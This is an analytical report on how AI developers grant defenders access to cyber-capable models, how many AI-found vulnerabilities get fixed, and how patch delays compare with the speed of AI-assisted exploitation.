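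How tightly to restrict access to a model depends on how dangerous it is. A developer can promote a low-risk model to everybody, give a riskier one to users it has checked and keeps monitoring, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful of users. Anthropic started near the strict end of this range with Mythos Preview and had moved towards the middle by October.

The developer then has to choose among defenders based on how much other people depend on them and how well they could use the model without losing control of it. Large software vendors do well on both counts. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits.

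A small hospital or water utility may be just as important to the people it serves but have nobody who could run the strongest models. It might be better off with a finished security product, a subsidy or a visiting team of experts. A government could even keep the most dangerous models to itself and use them to test other organisations' defences on request.

Glasswing started with the large vendors, which is a good choice for preventing attacks through unknown flaws in common software. It would have done little against WannaCry or the Change Healthcare attack, because neither relied on an unknown flaw.

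### Who is left out

Most operators of critical infrastructure were outside Glasswing. They can now apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most of them, but they must have multi-factor authentication and, every seven days, replace the keys their software uses to reach the model. From 15 December, stricter rules require phishing-resistant authentication. Anthropic has good reason to ask for this, since anyone who stole a member's login could also use the model. But the operators with the weakest security are the most likely to fail the entry conditions.

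Such an operator might get help through a security firm instead. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firm's own staff run the model and review the results. Each service needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Small open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, with a government photo ID and a paid plan. On the cheapest eligible plan, the Mythos models cost extra. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that work on open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But many maintainers lack time rather than tools, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

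Independent researchers can't join Anthropic's two higher tiers, so they don't get its help with building exploits. OpenAI released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

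Access also depends on location. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. If that is right, a foreign company running the same software as an American one could not have checked it with the same model. OpenAI has given its cyber models to several European agencies, but its $1 billion programme started with Americans.

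### Who should decide?

One objection to these programmes is that private companies decide who gets protection first. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after a week, but that is not an independent appeal. The companies also gain customers. A utility that builds its defences around free Daybreak credits may find it hard to leave when the credits run out.

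Anthropic's early choices can reasonably be defended. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Somebody therefore had to choose a small group to receive it, and Anthropic included direct rivals such as Google. A public body might have had more legitimacy, but it would have needed time to set up a selection process, and other developers would have been catching up in the meantime.

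OpenAI's preference for objective criteria removes some, but not all, of the discretion in deciding who gets access, because an identity check doesn't show what a person intends to do. OpenAI also still chooses who gets its most permissive models. Anthropic now publishes its criteria and takes applications, so the two companies' approaches are much more alike than they were in April.

Government involvement would make the choice of who gets the strongest models more accountable to that government's voters than to people abroad. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, which gives it influence over whether a foreign power company can test its grid with the least restricted model. It also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for any defenders abroad that relied on Mythos 5.

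### What keeps approved defenders from using the models

Even vetted users have had trouble with refusals. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The new tiers should reduce refusals, but a team that spends its first week dealing with them may stop using the models.

A lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU built a system for testing software using only publicly available models. Several AI agents each look for a different type of flaw by examining a program's source code and attacking a running copy. They share what they learn, and the system writes a patch for each flaw it confirms.

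CERT-EU says the system consistently finds real, exploitable flaws, but doesn't say how many. This is good evidence that a skilled team can do useful work without access to restricted models. But CERT-EU needed specialists in hacking, AI, incident response and threat intelligence, and a town's water company is unlikely to employ any of them.

Defenders also have to check the results. CERT-EU warns that models report flaws that don't exist, misjudge how serious flaws are and propose patches that cause new problems. A defender who installs one bad patch may take down a working system, whereas an attacker can discard a hundred bad leads and use the one that works.

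The cost of searching for bugs depends heavily on the size of the code. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, produced patches for 948 potential issues, and TechCrunch put the cost at $1.2 million. That is less than $1,300 per issue, which a large vendor would consider cheap. A volunteer project couldn't pay the total, but most are far smaller than the kernel.

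Data rules can prevent an organisation from using a model it could otherwise afford. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, a bank or public agency whose regulator forbids it to let Anthropic retain its data may be unable to use the model.

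### How much do members use their access?

OpenAI says thousands of defenders use Daybreak across its 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but it doesn't say how often or for what. It also held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half the US population, but as Help Net Security noted, that figure measures attendance. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group of its pilot for water systems and other public services.

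NATO is one of the few members with a published measure of use. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that it has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is enough for 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so NATO is clearly doing more than trying the model out. However, the figure is a maximum, and a team can use many tokens without making anything safer.

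Results are better evidence. The EU's cyber agency (ENISA) and CERT-EU used several leading models to review 27 software projects. The review found possible flaws, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers tested the findings on real devices and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had observed. These agencies have expert staff, so their success is weak evidence about what a local government could do.

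Anthropic has figures from 33 of Glasswing's members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

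Those 33 averaged about 3,900 flaws each, so they used the model heavily. If Glasswing had about 200 members, the others would need to have found about 3,100 each for Anthropic's estimate to be right. That seems optimistic, because most of them had joined in June or later and the heaviest users may have been the most likely to have figures to report.

Members also use the models for other work, and a count of flaws leaves out its benefits. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

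### How fast could use spread?

The Bass model, named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, is a standard description of how a new product spreads:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The rate p represents independent adoption, for instance by a utility that responds to a subsidy or a government warning. The rate q represents imitation, which has more effect as F grows because there are more users to copy. The last term, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to adopt. Starting from no adopters, the solution after t years is

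F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates for AI security tools.

| Annual rates | Adopted after one year | Adopted after five years |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 3.6% | 33% |
| Independent adoption doubled (p = 0.06, q = 0.38) | 7.0% | 52% |
| Imitation doubled (p = 0.03, q = 0.76) | 4.4% | 66% |

Doubling the rate of independent adoption increases uptake more in the first year than doubling the rate of imitation, but less by the fifth. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If defenders' head start is that short, subsidies, training and ready-made products should help more than waiting for organisations to copy their neighbours.

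The published membership figures are too sparse to estimate p and q for these programmes. Glasswing had about 50 members in April and announced about 150 more in June. The figure of 2,000 for Daybreak comes from a different company and counts workspaces as well as organisations. The companies also limit how many members they admit, so a curve fitted to membership would partly reflect their admissions policies. A useful fit would need regular counts of organisations that actually ran the tools.

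Even then, F would leave out organisations that never adopt. If only half of all utilities ever used such a tool, 33% of eventual adopters would be about 17% of utilities. The model also counts a small firm and Microsoft as one adopter each. If the first 3.6% included the companies that write the most widely used software, far more than 3.6% of computers could benefit, provided those companies fixed the flaws and owners installed the fixes.

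## How many of the flaws that AI finds are fixed?

By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in their code. That is about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of the possible flaws the models flagged. Companies that search their own software seem to fix a larger share, but they rarely say how many flaws they leave unfixed.

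The most detailed figures come from a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its scans of open-source projects. The dashboard was last updated on that date, and its figures don't cover what Glasswing members find in their own code.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainer without this check, often because the maintainer asked to see everything.

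| Stage | Findings | Share lost or still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 83.2% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 5.8% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 69.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | (separate route) |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 86.6% of candidates |
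| Maintainer replied | 3,635 | 28.5% of reports |
| Maintainer released a fix | 629 | 87.6% of reports |

Few findings are dropped because they are wrong. The firms rejected only 367, while more than 26,000 candidates were still waiting for a review or a direct report, even after allowing for duplicates and withdrawals. Another 4,147 confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic attributes this to a lack of capacity, but some of the 4,147 are probably duplicates, which it counts as confirmed but not as reported.

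Human labour limits how quickly flaws are reviewed, reported and repaired, and the models generate candidates much faster than people can deal with them. Between May and November the number of candidates rose by almost 15,000, while the total number of reports to maintainers rose by about 3,500. In June Patrick Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the 23,019 candidates then on the list would take about 2.4 years to work through. Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use.

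In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: many reports were still within the usual 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. The 90-day window no longer explains much. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been unfixed more than five months later, or somewhat less if the May total included duplicates.

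Maintainers fix serious flaws first. They had fixed 97 flaws by late May, according to Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding*, a post on a security consultancy's blog. Anthropic counted 75 fixes among the 530 flaws it considered high or critical in severity (14%), which leaves 22 among the other 1,066 (2%). The overall count therefore somewhat overstates the remaining danger.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217

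VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes. It takes this figure from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint of the full details. Anthropic publishes the details once the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check them against the hash.

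The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks them down:

- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 217 fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's total for reports. So the ledger probably still lists the other 412 fixed flaws as reported, rather than leaving them out.

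Part of the reason may be that Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing the details. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard already counted 421 fixes in early September. The 45 days had passed for all of those by November, so Anthropic must be holding many entries back for longer or failing to keep the ledger up to date. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, using public advisories and code changes as well as the ledger. A CVE doesn't guarantee a fix, but this is another sign that 217 is too low.

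Counts of recent fixes differ widely by source. VulnCheck says Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 over about the same period, which is still only one fix for every 57 new candidates.

VulnCheck also seems to misread the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as evidence that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would mark the entry as withdrawn. It also withdraws entries for other reasons, such as an edit to the details that creates a new entry.

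Garrity's September audit provides better evidence that other people found some flaws first. It identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Delay is therefore a real problem, but a much smaller one than the duplicates suggest.

The duplicates also meant that maintainers who were already short of time were getting reports of the same flaw more than once. Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard counts only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings that turned out to be duplicates, along with some it had withdrawn.

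VulnCheck also objects that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. This is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because VulnCheck counted only about 1% of all 2025 CVEs as used by attackers by the end of that year. A flaw may also go unused because a maintainer fixed it before anyone attacked it, which is the purpose of finding flaws.

### A bug is not always a vulnerability

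Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. It includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Because duplicates count as real, the rate could rise from 90.8% in May even as duplicates increased, a combination that VulnCheck found suspicious. The rate doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without a review.

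Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, has published his verdict on one batch of unreviewed reports. Anthropic emailed his team on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. By 9 November the team had published 34 of the 45 reports, according to VulnCheck. It had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that six were low-severity ones, and it had yet to assess the other nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave the result for all 45:

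- 5 low-severity vulnerabilities
- 36 bugs with no real security impact
- 3 that weren't bugs
- 1 that was completely wrong, with a suggested change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about

Of the model's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the firms' rate, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl has recently raised its own bar for what counts as one. Most of the problems were also theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them.

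Claude overrates severity in other projects too. In September, Garrity compared ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. This matters because overloaded maintainers use the rating to decide what to read first.

### Organisations that fix their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than 40% of the fixes that Anthropic had counted across the open-source projects it scanned by November. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

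Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has paid staff and controls the whole process. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how Mozilla connected the AI search to systems it already used for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The combined system wrote test cases, ran them on many temporary machines at once and filtered out problems that Mozilla already knew about. The remaining flaws went through Mozilla's normal bug tracking, triage, patch testing and release process, so nobody had to report them to an outside maintainer and wait for a reply.

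There is less evidence from other companies. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure that websites depend on, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. But Anthropic's account doesn't include how many of the bugs Cloudflare fixed.

Customers of Claude Security, a paid Anthropic scanning tool that used a weaker model than Mythos, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they patched faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. Shostack + Friends point out that Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the tool had found, or whether the 2,100 included flaws the customers already knew about.

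A fair comparison would need the share of known flaws that each organisation fixed, called remediation coverage. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) proposes counting only confirmed flaws, with duplicates removed, and not counting workarounds as fixes. Sistany concedes that a company could improve its score by searching less, so it should also publish what it scanned and how. Mozilla's 271 fixes are an impressive amount of work, but its coverage can't be calculated because the number of confirmed flaws it left unfixed is missing.

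### Why finding flaws isn't the expensive part

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the work into stages with separate costs and calculate the average cost of each flaw that a maintainer accepts as a genuine security problem:

cost per accepted flaw = (G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

G is the cost of generating candidates, V of validating them, R of preparing tests and patches, and T of the maintainer's own triage, review and release work. N is the number of candidates, and π is the share the maintainer accepts. Proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw costs extra.

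People have to check the bad candidates as well as the good ones, so each accepted flaw costs more when π, the share of candidates accepted, is low. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier search of Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 candidate reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. π was therefore 19.6%, or about five reports for every accepted flaw. They assume that each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, so validation would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. If running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000 in total, generating the reports would add $227 to $909 per accepted flaw.

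These figures are assumptions, not measurements of what Mozilla or Anthropic spent, but they show why cheaper models don't remove the bottleneck. If models were free, checking each report would still cost the same. More people would probably search for flaws, so maintainers would get more reports. Companies can budget for checking them, but many open-source maintainers do it unpaid on evenings and weekends.

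Better models could still help by raising π or by making each report easier to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done" because an engineer can verify it immediately. At curl, π was 11%, so the team read nine reports for each vulnerability. The team also learned of 36 ordinary bugs it could fix, which have no value in the formula.

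### Attempts to clear the backlog

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Maintainers check the results themselves, which relieves the bottleneck at the security firms. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), so it isn't meant for the projects with the worst backlogs. Maintainers had submitted 116 applications by the time Anthropic announced the service, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

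Professional testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Curl's results were much worse, probably because almost all of its reports were low severity to begin with and because its maintainers, not Anthropic, set the standard. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Maintainers can set how the scanner rates severity and which inputs it treats as untrusted, which might reduce unhelpful reports. Unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, which eases the pressure on maintainers but gives them less reason to hurry.

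Paying more people to triage would spare maintainers much of this work, and it might not cost very much. At the rates that Pesoli and colleagues assume, checking 26,000 waiting candidates would cost between $1.3 million and $13 million. The cost could be higher, because the firms also write reports, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security gives only credits. The company's earlier direct donations, which could pay for people's time, came to $4 million. Even if every candidate were triaged, maintainers would still have to fix the confirmed flaws, and they have fixed one in eight of the flaws already reported to them.

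AI-written patches are meant to speed up that last stage. At curl, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems were still open. AI patches for complex new flaws are often "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", according to a 1Password report cited in *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research. In August, Anthropic announced a scanning service that requires a person to approve every patch, according to TNW (2026).

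Research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests. Sistany explains that a plausible patch stops the original attack and passes the program's existing tests. Somebody has already located and described the flaws in such tests, so they are among the easiest to repair. He argues that writing the code is usually a small part of the job. Someone must also work out what else the change could break, adapt it to older versions that people still use and schedule a release. He knows of no published breakdown of the effort involved, so his argument is reasonable but not backed by data.

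If he is right, AI patches will fix the simple flaws but leave those that need a redesign. Some of the remaining flaws are especially useful to attackers, because many other parts of the program depend on the faulty design. A project could then fix 80% of its flaws but remove much less than 80% of the risk.

Another approach is to stop attackers from reaching code that may contain flaws. This protects against any flaws in that code, including those nobody has found. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach even if the administrator had turned the feature off. The maintainers' first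 fix left two gaps, which Claude found. Their second fix reduced the code that people can reach before logging in by about a fifth in the default version.

The White House has tried to coordinate the work through Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said in July that it was meant to coordinate scans, validate findings and decide what to fix first, across open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic says it supports the project. Several companies now search the same programs with similar models, so a clearinghouse could help by matching their findings before anyone contacts the maintainer. The maintainer would then get one checked report instead of several unchecked ones.

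Public evidence of Gold Eagle's results is scarce, and a clearinghouse doesn't supply the people who write and release fixes. A national clearinghouse would also be an obvious target if it collected confirmed flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Sistany points out that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because the attacker doesn't have to search for them.

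## How long do fixes take to reach the systems at risk?

A published fix protects the machines that install it, but for a while it can put the rest in more danger, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new instead of searching the whole program.

In August 2026, hackers exploited two flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and several other browsers. Programmers had already fixed the flaws in the public code, but the browsers people were using didn't have the fixes yet. The security company Proofpoint thinks the attack's author probably used those fixes to develop it, according to TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware*. Four hacking groups used the attack within about a week and made little effort to hide, perhaps because they knew it would soon stop working.

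More often the delay comes after the release, while owners take time to install the fix. On 29 July 2026, Broadcom released a fix for a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their virtual servers. Attackers were using the flaw by 3 August, at first apparently for spying. On 14 September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that ransomware groups were using it too, according to SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns*. A company that installed the fix in late August was too late to stop the first attacks but may still have avoided the ransomware.

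### How quickly owners install fixes

Attackers began 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by exploiting flaws, and 13% by using stolen credentials. These shares come from 19,905 breaches and exclude those caused by mistakes or insiders. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, supplied the data, so breaches that nobody noticed or reported are missing. The data end in autumn 2025, before the strongest hacking models existed.

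CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these, compared with 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 43-day figure probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, so it would understate how long fixes take. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before. Verizon's researchers think this workload did more than AI to increase break-ins through software flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

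An October 2026 report by Moody's, a credit rating firm, found slower repairs. The median time from disclosure to patch was 87 days for flaws attackers were known to have exploited and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The data came from Bitsight, a security ratings firm, and covered flaws disclosed in the two years before February 2026. Moody's acknowledges that repair times may have changed since then.

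*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, covering four years. In 2025, 35% of the copies of a known exploited flaw were still open 28 days after CISA listed it, compared with 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a copy to closing it held steady at nine days, but companies had far more to fix. The records come from organisations that pay for Qualys's tools to track their flaws, so they may be better organised than most. Qualys also contributed data to Verizon, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

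Companies say they fix flaws much faster. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organisations, 9% claimed to fix serious flaws within a day and 74% within one to seven days, according to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*. The survey's sponsor sells protection for unpatched software. Respondents may have reported how long a fix usually takes rather than how long it takes to reach the last machine.

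A count of old flaws can make fixes look slower than they are. The scanning firm Detectify looked at the serious flaws open on 1,293 customers' internet-facing systems on a single day. The share that were more than 90 days old ranged from 86% in the US to 97% in the Nordic countries, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). But a single-day count misses most flaws that are fixed quickly, so it overrepresents those that stay open for a long time. Nordic customers had the oldest backlog, yet over the lifetime of their accounts they had closed a larger share of serious flaws than American or British customers.

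### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Estimates of the time from disclosure to first attack range from a few months to less than zero, meaning the attack came before disclosure. Rapid7's figures below are taken from Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), Flashpoint's from TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, VulnCheck's from Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, and Google's from CERT-EU.

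| Company | Time to exploitation | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Average 3 days; 71% within a week | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Flashpoint | Average 44 days in 2025 | Exploited flaws from CISA's catalogue and its own records |
| VulnCheck | Median 80 days; 23.4% within 24 hours | Exploited flaws, timed from publication of the CVE |
| Google | Average minus 7 days | Newly disclosed flaws, including those attacked before a fix existed |

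Google's average is negative because an attack on a zero-day counts as a negative delay. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero, even if most attacks come after the fix. Rapid7's short average suggests that it counted mainly recent flaws, and a quarterly report can't include attacks that start after it is published. VulnCheck's figures may be the most informative, because they show both the many attacks that start immediately and the others that start later.

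All four leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited. Microsoft counts only about 2,000 flaws used in real attacks out of nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999. Attackers are therefore unlikely to exploit an ordinary new flaw within three days.

Exploits for old flaws also stay in demand. Between January 2023 and January 2026, 70% of the exploits that buyers requested on underground markets were for flaws more than two years old, according to IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026), which covered research by TrendAI. A request doesn't prove that an attack followed, but buyers evidently expect to find machines years behind on updates.

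### The half-life calculation

A simple model connects the speed of repairs to the number of systems an attacker can reach. Suppose the share of systems without the fix halves every 30 days (an illustrative figure). After t days, the share still open is

S(t) = 2^(−t/30)

After 90 days, the share of systems still vulnerable has halved three times, to 12.5%. If an exploit arrives on day 5, 89% of systems are vulnerable to it, compared with 35% if it arrives on day 45.

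The next table repeats the calculation for other half-lives. The 7-day and 15-day figures are also illustrations. The 369-day figure is an older measurement for network appliances, from Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*.

| Half-life | Open on day 5 | Open on day 45 | Open on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 61% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 15 days | 79% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 30 days | 89% | 35% | 12.5% |
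| 369 days | 99% | 92% | 84% |

Faster patching helps much more against late attacks than early ones. Cutting the half-life from 30 days to 15 reduces the number of unpatched systems by about 11% on day 5 and about 65% on day 45. The vCenter attackers arrived by day 5, and CISA's ransomware warning came on day 47. Companies that patched twice as fast would have been much safer from the ransomware but only slightly safer from the first spies. Installing a fix also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

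In practice, more systems stay unpatched for a long time than the model predicts. The formula gives every unpatched system the same chance of getting the fix on any given day, about 2.3% with a 30-day half-life. But owners update the easy machines first, so those left are increasingly laptops that rarely connect, forgotten servers and systems that an update might break.

In Cyentia's data, half the flaws on Windows machines were gone after 36 days. About 15% of flaws on Windows and Mac machines remained after a year, compared with the 0.1% or so that would have remained if flaws had kept disappearing at a constant rate. In newer data from Qualys, the share still open levels off at 9%, or roughly 47 million unfixed instances of flaws that attackers are known to use. A worm such as WannaCry, which struck 59 days after the fix was released, can do great damage through the machines that are still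 unpatched.

### Browsers, servers and abandoned devices

Products that update themselves get fixes fastest. Firefox downloads an update in the background and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically offers a fix to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. But even for Firefox, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public code and the release that contained it, based on 18 fixes.

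Servers take longer because a bad update can stop a whole business. Before installing one, a careful team tests it, makes a backup, plans how to undo it and waits for a quiet period. Cybernews reports Microsoft's figures for the median time to patch:

- Windows workstations: about two weeks
- Windows servers: more than a month
- Linux servers and macOS applications: sometimes more than ten weeks
- network appliances: sometimes more than a year

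Network appliances, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect an office to the internet, are among the slowest systems to get a fix. They are also among the easiest to reach, because they have to be exposed to the internet to work. Flashpoint found that attackers target them first.

Industrial controllers and medical devices often can't stop for an update. Their owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, or for the manufacturer if no one else can change the software. A device whose maker has stopped issuing updates, such as an unsupported home router, never gets a fix. It stays vulnerable until someone unplugs it, so adding its flaw to a list of repairs doesn't help its owner.

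The speed of fixes also varies by type of organisation. Public bodies in Detectify's data resolved 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days, while consumer goods companies resolved 46.2%. Detectify's chief executive blames old equipment, slow purchasing rules, a shortage of specialists and systems that belong to another department. Hospitals and schools also tend to be slow, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*, which reported on Moody's research. Defenders at such organisations may lack the authority to fix flaws they know about.

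### AI and the race to use known flaws

Turning a fix into an attack used to take rare expertise, which gave defenders some time. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens this delay. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from the 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. It built another eight from 21 Windows fixes, for an average of about $2,000 each.

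Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, managed two exploits on Firefox and none on Windows.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon. Their results support the claim about speed better than the one about expertise, because they prepared the files and test machines themselves. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits help only an attacker who already has an account on the machine. A real attacker would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

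Other reports support this, though each describes a single case. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes a security company's test in which an AI tool helped produce an attack 51 minutes after the release of a fix for Drupal, a program for running websites. A researcher had to step in when the model got stuck. The article estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream saw a real attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure, though the speed alone doesn't prove that the attacker used AI.

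There is less evidence of AI in actual attacks. Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security. This could be an undercount, since a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. One expert said the vCenter attack "screams" AI-assisted development, but the only reason he gave was its speed.

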